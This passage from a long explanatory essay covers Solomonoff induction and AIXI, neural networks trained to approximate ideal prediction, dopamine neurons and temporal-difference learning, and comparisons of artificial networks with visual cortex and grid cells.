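No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. Finding the shortest program for something means checking all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and no general method can tell which ones do. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the measure into a practical test, but a test can only sample the environments. In 2018 the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concluded that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's prediction method can have any of that method's optimality properties, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

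The theory also doesn't specify which reference machine to use. For a predictor, the choice has a limited effect on the number of mistakes. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator, and if the translator is *c* bits long, the limit on mistakes rises by at most *c*. But *c* may be large. On another machine, the 5-bit program in the example might need 9 bits and the 9-bit program only 5, which would reverse the 94% prediction.

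A bad reference machine can harm an agent much more, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. Jan Leike and Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) by constructing a machine on which the shortest programs describe environments that give zero reward forever after any departure from a fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects to keep earning some reward that way, so it never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist. The routine can be almost any behaviour that a computer can carry out, however foolish.

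Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes another bad machine, for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. Each program on this machine begins with extra bits that scramble the agent's actions, swapping "left" and "right" in some rounds. Every pattern of swaps has equal weight, so all plans look equally good to the agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some deliberate exploration can reduce such problems. For example, the agent can randomly pick an environment it still considers possible, with probability proportional to that environment's weight, and act for a while as if it were real. This helps AIXI learn eventually, but it doesn't identify a good machine to start with.

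A learner needs some inductive bias, a built-in preference among explanations that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996, shows why. If all possible worlds count equally, every learner has the same average success on cases it hasn't seen. For example, the next ten symbols of a binary sequence could turn out in 1,024 ways. Any method of guessing gets an average of 5 symbols right over all of them, so a method that always bets against past experience does as well as one that learns from it.

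The 2014 forum post dismisses theorems of this kind as uninteresting, because we only need an intelligence that does well in most environments. But what counts as "most" depends on how much weight each environment gets. If all 1,024 continuations get equal weight, every method gets about half of the symbols right in most of them. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the theorem by giving some continuations more weight than others, and the reference machine determines which ones get more. Lisp happened to make elementary mathematics simple for Lenat's AM, but Solomonoff's theory doesn't guarantee that a given reference machine makes our world simple.

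### Whether a perfect reasoner is a useful model

Ngo had objected to studying a perfect reasoner. He compared the approach to Einstein's thought experiments about very high speeds, but wasn't sure it would have worked in biology. He asked whether anyone would have discovered evolution by doing mathematics about organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children. He also thought that if AIXI isn't worth studying, then AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and running time, probably isn't either, though he said he knew almost nothing about it.

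Demski considered AIXI a fruitful idea because it quantifies simplicity, but he agreed that AIXItl was the wrong way to adapt it to limited computing power. He preferred logical induction, the theory of limited reasoners he had defended against Ngo. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published it in 2016. Logical induction deals with a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory leaves out. Whether the millionth digit of π is a 7 is already settled, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the answer. A reasoner that hasn't done the calculation has to assign a probability, and 10% seems sensible.

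Garrabrant and his colleagues treated such probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "the millionth digit is a 7" pays 1 if the statement turns out true. The traders are all the programs that can decide fairly quickly what to buy and sell. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in statements like this one at 20%, a trader could get steadily richer by selling them. Its prices must therefore approach 10%, unless some fairly quick program can find a pattern in the digits. The group proved that an ordinary computer program can meet this standard.

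That program would still need far too much computing power to be practical, as Demski acknowledged, so logical induction doesn't explain much about how a brain manages with so little.

Carnot's ideal engine was useful partly because engineers could calculate how far a real engine fell short of it. Nobody can calculate in general how far a real system falls short of AIXI. But researchers can calculate the ideal answer for some restricted kinds of prediction, and they have compared trained networks with it.

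### Training networks to approximate the ideal predictor

Grau-Moya's group at Google DeepMind, which included Hutter, trained networks to predict sequences that each came from a randomly chosen source. The networks were penalized more the less probability they gave to each symbol that appeared. Under this scoring, the best strategy is to average the sources' predictions, giving more weight to the sources that the symbols so far make more likely. If the sources are random programs, this strategy is Solomonoff's method of prediction.

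Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained several kinds of neural network on these outputs. They also trained networks on 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on data from random sources in which the chance of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An exact ideal predictor exists for these random sources.

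The largest networks matched that ideal predictor almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they had trained on. On sequences four times as long, Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, failed badly, while an older type called the LSTM did better. The exact method works at any length, so the Transformers had learned to give the ideal answers without learning a procedure that always produces them. Tests on 256 symbols alone would not have revealed this.

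For random programs, the researchers could compare the networks only with a loose estimate of how well Solomonoff's method would do. All of the networks beat the estimate, and larger ones generally did better. Transformers trained on random programs also improved slightly on the 15 tasks. This shows that ordinary training can move a network some way towards the ideal. But the researchers chose the data so that the best possible network would be Solomonoff's predictor, so this isn't a case of an independent system turning out to resemble AIXI's predictor.

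Large language models are better evidence in this respect, because nobody designed their training data to match Solomonoff's theory. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that these models also approximate his method, though they say the gap is still large. Part of their evidence comes from compression, since anything that predicts data well can also compress it. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained only on text, compressed a set of images to 48% of their original size, while PNG, a format made for images, compressed them to 62%. Much smaller networks trained on text made the image data larger.

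*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression shows only that a model has found statistical regularities, not that it weights programs by their length. The results with images make it unlikely that Chinchilla had learned only facts about text, but the objection still holds, because many methods that don't weight programs this way can also exploit regularities in images. Genewein and colleagues also report that several leading models failed a test. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a reasoner that updates correctly can't expect its beliefs to drift in a predictable direction, but the models' predictions did drift. The researchers attribute this to the gap between real networks and perfectly trained ones.

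A predictor can be close to the ideal on average and still make very large errors on some sources. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), an October preprint, studies such predictors. Suppose a source produces an opening that appears in only one training sequence in a million, and a network guesses blindly for the 10,000 symbols after it. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the network's average loss per sequence, so training would do little to correct it. On that source, the network's total squared error would be about 5,000, while the ideal predictor's could be as low as 14. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all of their proofs, then checked them.

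### What existing systems could supply

One remedy that follows from Li and Teng's results is to give rare but important kinds of source a larger share of the training data. The theory can't determine which kinds are important. Brains and language models contain some information about this, because evolution shaped brains in our world and people wrote the text that models learn from. Grau-Moya and colleagues saw this as an advantage of language models over their own networks, since random programs are rarely about anything that matters to people.

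The theory can use such information. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that one can make some programs much more likely than others without losing Solomonoff's guarantee, provided every program keeps some chance of being picked. They favoured sequences of instructions that tended to do something interesting, and got 137 times as many interesting programs. In principle, one could instead favour the kinds of program that have predicted our world well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal way to learn these preferences from experience, but no computer can carry it out either.

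Past experience also makes searching faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* considers a system that tries possible solutions until one works. The search takes about 2^*l* × *T* steps, where *l* is the length of the solution's description in bits and *T* is the time needed to run it. If a piece of code often appears in successful solutions, the system can give it a short name. Shortening a description from 30 bits to 20 in this way makes the search about 1,000 times faster. The speedup depends on new problems resembling old ones, so researchers have to study actual problems to find out which shortcuts are useful.

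Some shortcuts need no stock of past solutions. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a small network that starts untrained on each visual reasoning puzzle and looks for a short description of that puzzle alone. It solved about 20% of the puzzles in one test set. As with AM, part of the credit belongs to the designers, who built in preferences suited to these puzzles, such as treating colours as interchangeable.

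Acting is harder to approximate than predicting. A network trained on records of expert play learns that strong moves usually come from players in strong positions. When it plays, it may treat a move it chose itself as a sign that its position is good. AIXI doesn't make this mistake, because it updates only on what the environment does in response, but it has to search through every possible future. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant, avoids much of that search by learning to predict its own later actions. It provably approaches AIXI's performance in the long run but, like AIXI, is impossible to compute.

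Nobody has yet extracted a bias from a brain or a large network that could be built into the theory. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear why large models cope with unfamiliar tasks. The training data may have been so broad that few tasks are really new, or the network's design may favour the right explanations. Researchers would need to copy the mixture of data in the first case and the network's design in the second.

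## Dopamine neurons and a learning algorithm from AI

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a way to learn which situations lead to reward without AIXI's impossibly long search. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, and many AI programs have used it since. In the mid-1990s, neuroscientists noticed that certain cells in monkeys' brains fire in much the same pattern as the error a TD program calculates. These cells release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation. This is the best-known match between an algorithm from AI and recordings from a brain.

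### How temporal-difference learning works

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may walk many steps before it reaches the dead end, and then it has to work out which turn was the mistake. TD learning deals with this by giving every situation, or state, a value, which is a prediction of all the reward still to come. Later rewards count for less, because the learner multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step it has to wait. At each step it calculates an error:

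error = reward + γ × value of the next state − value of the present state

It then adds a fraction of the error to the value of the current state. This fraction is called the learning rate. The rat can learn before it reaches the end of the maze. If a step leads somewhere more promising than predicted, the place the rat just left should have a higher value too.

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice arrives. The numbers are invented: the juice is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the state before it keeps a value of 0.

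| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, with no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, going from the light to the pause produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light to about 0.23. On the third trial the light also produces an error. Eventually the pause has a value of 1, so the juice produces no error and only the light is still a surprise. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

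### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this error with recordings that Schultz's laboratory had made from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment when the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, with no other cue in between, so the monkey's brain must have stored a prediction of when the juice was due.

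Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They responded similarly to juice and to a piece of apple, so they seemed to be broadcasting a single number, as a TD program does. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected an earlier paper on this idea seven times before one published it in 1996.

Later experiments tested the match more precisely. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a multi-step task in which monkeys' chance of reward rose towards the end. The predicted total of future reward therefore peaked in the middle of the sequence, and the monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the errors that TD learning implies.

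The simple model does less well on timing. When the juice came half a second late, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual time, then rose in a burst when the juice arrived. When the juice came half a second early, the neurons fired a burst but their firing did not dip afterwards. The model's prediction depends only on the time since the light, so it produces a dip at the usual time even if the juice has already come. The model also has a built-in clock, with a separate weight for every moment after the light. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how a brain tracks such intervals.

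### What the match adds to animal psychology

TD learning and the monkeys' neurons are not independent examples, because Sutton and Barto based their algorithm partly on experiments with animals. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea back to psychologists who found that animals learn from surprises. In a typical experiment, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps giving the food. The rat learns nothing about the sound, although food follows it every time. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained such results with a simple rule:

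change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted by all the cues present)

The light already predicts all of the food, so the error is zero and the sound gains no strength. TD learning applies the same idea at every moment instead of once per trial, and includes predictions of later rewards. It derives partly from a rule that psychologists fitted to animal behaviour, so it isn't surprising that an animal's brain contains something that resembles that rule.

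But the recordings did add evidence that behaviour alone couldn't provide. Other psychologists had explained the rat's failure to learn about the sound by changes in attention, without this kind of error. Behaviour also couldn't show that a brain calculates the error explicitly, or that one small group of neurons sends it to many other regions. And the Rescorla-Wagner rule has only one error per trial, so it doesn't explain why the burst moves to the light.

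Evidence from outside psychology also suggests that TD learning is a good procedure. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, its predictions converge on the correct values. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro used it to train a backgammon program that played nearly as well as the best humans. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 had already used the main idea, by adjusting its score for a position towards the score of a later position. Because Samuel was trying to win at checkers rather than explain animals, his program is a better independent example than Sutton and Barto's algorithm, though a cruder one.

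### Neurons that predict different amounts

An ordinary TD program learns one prediction for each state, the average of the rewards that might follow. In 2017, AI researchers at DeepMind introduced a version that learns many predictions at once. They designed it to improve game-playing programs, and it more than doubled the performance of some systems.

This version, distributional reinforcement learning, changes the TD rule only by letting learners weight positive and negative errors differently. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of either 0 or 10, with equal chances. An ordinary learner weights both kinds of error equally and settles on a prediction of 5. A learner that gives positive errors three times as much weight settles on 7.5, where the weighted errors balance. One that gives negative errors three times as much weight settles on 2.5. A set of such predictions, from pessimistic to optimistic,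 describes the range of likely rewards. A reward of 5 then produces negative errors for the optimistic predictions and positive errors for the pessimistic ones.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in existing mouse recordings from a Harvard laboratory. In one experiment the mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. The neurons switched from dips to bursts at very different amounts, whereas they should all have switched at about the same amount if they used the same average. When the mice got 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The neurons that switched at larger amounts also gave more weight to positive errors, as the theory requires.

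In a second experiment, different smells signalled to the mice a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% smell and 9 had significantly pessimistic ones. About 3 would do so by chance. Dabney and colleagues also reconstructed the approximate spread of rewards from the neurons' responses.

This is better evidence of convergence than the original match, because engineers developed the new version to improve their programs, not to describe animals. Neuroscientists had noticed that dopamine neurons vary, but mostly attributed the variation to measurement error, and one early paper mentioned it only in a footnote. The samples are small, however, and most animals had too few recorded neurons to analyze separately. In the second experiment, the mouse with the most recorded neurons had 17, of which 4 were optimistic and 5 were pessimistic.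 *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports the same pattern in a region of the primate cortex, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Neurons with different time scales

The discount factor may vary between neurons too. With a single discount factor, a learner can't tell a small reward soon from a large one later. If the factor is 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 4 after three seconds both have a value of 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 0.9 and about 2.9. A learner with both factors can work out how much reward it will get and how long it has to wait.

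In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate four smells with water that came after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew. The discount factors of 50 neurons averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could use the neurons' combined responses to estimate when the water was due.

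They also recorded neurons as mice approached a reward in a virtual corridor. Some neurons became more active during the approach and others less active, and different discount factors could explain both patterns. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45. The correlation is only moderate, but it suggests that the time scale is partly a property of the neuron and not just of the task.

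In this case the theory came from thinking about animals. People and animals usually discount rewards steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. No single discount factor can produce this pattern, but in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) had shown that many simple learners with different discount factors can produce it together.

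These extensions make TD learning more realistic, but also more flexible. A theory that allows each neuron its own optimism and time scale can fit many more recordings than the 1997 model could. Other findings require further changes. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that rats' dopamine neurons respond to cues that have never come before a reward, if the rat can infer that the cues are valuable. Plain TD learning doesn't make such inferences.

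### Learning backwards from the reward

Some neuroscientists think dopamine doesn't signal a prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause, and that dopamine signals how strongly they associate a cue with the reward. Their model is called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

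A TD learner asks how much reward follows a cue. ANCCR starts from how often the cue came before a reward, and converts the answer with Bayes' rule:

chance of reward given the cue = chance of the cue given a reward × rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues

If a mouse hears a tone 20 times in an hour and gets 10 rewards, 9 of them preceded by the tone, the chance that the tone leads to a reward is 0.9 × 10 ÷ 20, or 45%. This model can also produce a burst at the cue and a dip when a reward fails to arrive, so the classic recordings are consistent with both accounts.

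The same laboratory has since reported a result that ordinary TD learning doesn't explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice with about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn this. Mice with ten minutes between trials needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group. Limiting mice with one-minute gaps to six trials a day, the same number as the ten-minute group, did not make them learn in fewer trials. The pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes but not for gaps of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

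ANCCR implies this pattern because it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives. If rewards are ten times rarer, each update has to count for ten times as much to cover the same stretch of past experience. In TD learning, researchers can set the learning rate to whatever fits. Burke and colleagues compared the models on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better. ANCCR scored 347 and an ordinary TD model about 446. Scaling the TD model's learning rate to the gap between rewards brought its score to 353. They called this adjustment ad hoc, and the adjusted model also got the final size of the dopamine response wrong. Still, the close scores suggest that the evidence is more about how fast animals learn than about what dopamine signals.

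The dips are a more direct test. In the invented example above, withholding the juice on the third trial would give an error of −0.75, while the error at the light is only 0.20. The dip should therefore appear no later than the response to the cue. When Burke and colleagues rewarded only half of the trials, the response to the tone appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after 107. They acknowledge that a TD model could explain this if animals learned when a reward was coming after learning that it was coming.

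Defenders of TD learning have found results that favour it. One way to weaken the link between a cue and a reward is to give extra rewards without the cue. Under ANCCR, it shouldn't matter whether another cue announces the extra rewards, because either way the first cue comes before a smaller share of all rewards. Under TD learning, unannounced rewards should weaken the link more, because they raise the value of the state before the cue and so make the cue less of an improvement. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards did weaken the link more.

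*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) answers that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. The extra rewards would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, so the original link would survive longer. This is plausible, but it means ANCCR also needs an extra assumption.

*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that is hard to explain with the simplest TD model. Rats learned that two cues predicted two different foods, and then also got one of the foods without any cue. They became less eager to approach only when they saw or heard the cue for that food. A prediction error based on total reward, whatever its kind, doesn't easily produce such a specific change. Schultz and colleagues had warned of this problem in 1997, noting that an animal learning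 from a single number might approach food when it was thirsty.

In 2026 the dispute is unresolved. Dudhabhate and Costa acknowledge the controversy but still count the prediction-error hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats the hypothesis as the standard account and looks for the wiring that compares values at successive moments. So far each side has accommodated most of the other's results by adding to its own model. Both accept that dopamine helps animals learn which events lead to reward, but they disagree about the calculation involved.

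### How much of intelligence this covers

Schultz and colleagues also simulated a creature with three cells, each responding to how much of one colour was in view. Blue blocks contained the most reward and red blocks the least. With experience, the creature learned one weight for each colour, and the TD error rose whenever it looked towards more blue. By moving in those directions, it could find the best rewards. The creature had a working TD error, but it stored only three numbers, and few people would call it intelligent.

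Its designers had chosen colour as the feature that mattered. An animal has to work out for itself which features of its surroundings to attach values to, whereas the TD rule takes those features as given. The gap is larger still if Pope is right that brains learn relatively little from reward. If dopamine neurons turn out to calculate exactly the TD error, evolution and engineers will have arrived at the same solution to one learning problem. But that solution would apply equally to a monkey, a backgammon program and the three-celled creature, so it can't explain why the monkey can do so many things that the other two can't.

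## Artificial networks compared with visual cortex and grid cells

Neuroscientists have compared the features that artificial networks learn with those that brains use in two well-studied cases, vision and navigation. Networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of neurons in monkeys surprisingly well, and some networks trained to track position developed units resembling the grid cells of rats. In both cases, researchers claimed that the network and the brain used the same solution. Critics answered that a network can match recordings from a brain without working like one, and that researchers had sometimes made design choices that produced the match.

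### Image networks that copied the brain

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, fired most when a bar or edge at a particular angle appeared at a particular spot in the cat's view. Others, called complex cells, fired for an edge at the right angle anywhere in a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested in 1962 that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells.

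In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network called the neocognitron, which alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that tolerated small shifts in a feature's position. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Its descendants, convolutional networks, came to dominate image recognition after 2012.

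Fukushima took the layout of the convolutional network from the visual cortex, so the match between the two isn't independent. The same is true of HMAX, a model of the primate visual system used in *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing* to study how people recognise faces. The units in HMAX's lowest layer respond to edges at set angles because its designers meant them to represent simple cells.

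Fukushima's most useful idea was to give every part of the image identical copies of each detector. This idea didn't come from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, in which simple cells varied a good deal in size and shape. A 5 × 5 pixel detector shared across 576 positions needs only 25 weights, while separate detectors would need 14,400. The network also has far less to learn, since an edge detector that works in one corner will work in the others.

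### Edge detectors derived from photographs

Bruno Olshausen and David Field found a way to get edge detectors without copying them. In 1996 they looked for a set of detectors that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs while most of the detectors stayed inactive. This strategy is called sparse coding, and in a simple version it means making the following cost as small as possible:

cost = error in the rebuilt patch + λ × total activity of the detectors

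The number λ determines how heavily activity counts. Suppose a patch contains a line of nine bright pixels, each with a brightness of 1. Single-pixel detectors can rebuild the line exactly, but nine of them must be active at a level of 1, for a total of 9. One detector shaped like the line, with a weight of 1/3 for each pixel, rebuilds it just as well with an activity of 3. The comparison is fair because the squares of each detector's weights add up to 1. If lines and edges are common in photographs, detectors shaped like them can rebuild the photographs with less total activity.

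Olshausen and Field's program started with random detectors. It repeatedly found the activities with the lowest penalty for a batch of patches, then altered the detectors slightly to reduce that penalty further. Most of the detectors became small edge detectors with various angles, positions and sizes, much like simple cells.

This is better evidence than HMAX's edge detectors, because Olshausen and Field supplied only photographs and a principle. Principal component analysis, which looks for the patterns that account for most of the variation between patches, is also a reasonable principle, but it failed, producing stripes that spread over the whole patch. When Olshausen and Field trained their program on artificial images of scattered single pixels, it learned single-pixel detectors, so the edges must have come from the photographs.

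Olshausen and Field already knew about simple cells and were trying to explain them, so they weren't predicting anything new. Other principles have since produced similar detectors. The model in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* learned only to predict the next moments of a film from the last few. It developed units resembling simple and complex cells, and predicted neurons' responses to films of natural scenes at least as well as networks trained to recognise images. A later version, in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, reproduced features of several visual areas with little adjustment. The convolutional network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 also learned edge detectors in its first layer, starting from random weights.

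Learners with very different objectives all develop edge detectors. This makes edge detectors a fairly convincing case of convergence, but it also means that finding them in a brain reveals little about the brain's objective. They seem to depend more on what the natural world looks like than on what the learner does with the information.

### Predicting neurons with an image network

Detecting edges is an early step in vision. In monkeys and humans, signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through an area called V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. For decades, no model predicted with much success how IT neurons respond to ordinary pictures.

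In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT compared these areas with a convolutional network. They had trained the network to name objects, without using any neural recordings. They showed macaques 5,760 pictures of 64 objects, such as cars, animals and faces, in varying positions and sizes on unrelated backgrounds, while electrodes recorded neural activity at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

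No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers used linear regression. They predicted each site's response to a picture from a weighted sum of the activities of many units:

predicted response = *w*₁ × unit 1 + *w*₂ × unit 2 + …

They fitted these weights on some of the pictures and tested the predictions on the rest. The network's top layer explained about 48.5% of the variance in IT, and the layer below it explained about 52% in V4. These percentages exclude the random variation in a monkey's responses to the same picture, which no model could predict.

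Among the many networks the group tried, those better at naming objects tended to predict IT better. The order of the layers also matched the order of the brain areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the same pattern for another network, with early layers predicting V4 best and later ones predicting IT best. This seemed to be convergence on something more complicated than edges, because nobody had given the network information about what IT neurons respond to. But it was partly copying, since the network's layout came from Hubel and Wiesel.

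### Texture and shape

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argued in 2023 that successful predictions of this kind don't show that a network sees as people do. In ordinary photographs, different features tend to occur together, such as a cat's outline and its fur. If a neuron responds to the outline and a network unit responds to the fur, the unit will still predict the neuron's responses well on ordinary photographs. Bowers and his colleagues wanted researchers to run experiments that separate such features, as psychologists do.

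Robert Geirhos and colleagues had already done this for shape and texture. In a 2019 study, they altered pictures, for example by filling a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard image network did so 22% of the time. People and the network would have agreed on nearly all the unaltered pictures.

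The texture bias came partly from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted many photographs in the styles of different paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the object. The same type of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. Later networks came closer to people even without this training. In 2023 a very large Google network chose the shape 87% of the time.

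Bowers and his colleagues received many replies. DiCarlo, Yamins and others agreed that the current models were imperfect, but pointed out that no rival theory could predict neural responses or behaviour as accurately for an arbitrary picture. They proposed turning the psychologists' experiments into further tests of the models. Other modellers replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the whole approach. Both replies are reasonable, but if modellers can always build another network, finding one that fits the brain is less impressive. The same is true of TD learning, whose more flexible versions can fit more recordings.

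In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that should make chosen sites in a monkey's V4 fire as strongly as possible. Most of the sites fired more strongly than they had for any natural photograph in the study. Many of the images looked like nothing in nature, so the result is harder to explain by features that merely occur together in natural photographs. The network must have captured something about what these neurons respond to, even if it computes its answer differently.

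### Whether better networks are more like brains

If object recognition has one best solution, networks should become more brain-like as they get better at it. In 2018, DiCarlo's group and its collaborators started Brain-Score, a public ranking that combines tests of how well a network predicts behaviour and activity in several visual areas. Accuracy and Brain-Score rose together until networks could correctly label about 70% of the pictures in a standard test. Beyond that point, more accurate networks no longer had clearly better scores.

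In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported on more than 600 networks they had trained under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like people's, but their match with recorded neurons levelled off. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues had found that the most accurate recent networks predicted IT less well than earlier ones did.

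Also in 2025, Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta found a more favourable trend when they compared human brain scans with versions of an image network that had learned without labels. The versions differed in size, amount of training and the kind of picture they were trained on. Larger networks with more training matched the scans better, especially if the pictures resembled what people see. Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so the two 2025 results could both be right. Either way, greater accuracy alone doesn't reliably make a network more like a brain, and there is probably more than one good way to recognise objects.

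### Grid cells and how they could track position

Rodents can return home in a roughly straight line after wandering in the dark. To do this they have to keep adding up their own movements, a calculation called path integration. In 2005 neuroscientists in Norway discovered neurons in rats, now called grid cells, that seemed well suited to it. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, whose place cells typically fire at only one or a few spots.

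Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. A rodent has only a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement suits path integration. A corridor with 12 positions, numbered from 0 to 11, illustrates their argument. One module has three cells that take turns, so each fires at every third position, and another has four cells that each fire at every fourth. With the cells also numbered from 0, position 5 activates cell 2 in the first module and cell 1 in the second. Each position activates a different pair, so seven cells can distinguish 12 positions, while place cells that each fire at one spot would need 12. A step forward activates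 the next cell in each module wherever the animal is, so the brain needs only one rule for updating its estimate of the animal's position.

Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete designed a network of this kind by hand. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), they showed that it could track position accurately and produce patterns like those of grid cells. These models depend on cells that respond to both a grid of positions and a direction of movement. As the animal moves, these cells shift activity to neighbouring grid cells. Rats have such cells, and recent estimates of the connections between them and ordinary grid cells match the models.

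But building a grid into a network doesn't explain why evolution would have produced one, so some neuroscientists looked for an explanation by training networks instead.

### Networks that developed grids in training

In 2018 two groups reported that networks could learn grid-like patterns without having them built in. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to work out their position in a simulated room from their velocity. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their units also receive input from the network's own previous activity, which lets them retain information about earlier positions. Some units developed grid-like patterns, and others fired at the room's borders or in parallel bands. Neuroscientists had observed all of these types in animals, and during training the types appeared in an order consistent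 with the one seen in young animals.

DeepMind (2018) trained a more complicated network on a similar task and also found grid-like units. An artificial agent with these units could take shortcuts through a virtual environment. Many people saw the result as independent support for the theory that brains have grid cells because these cells are good for navigation.

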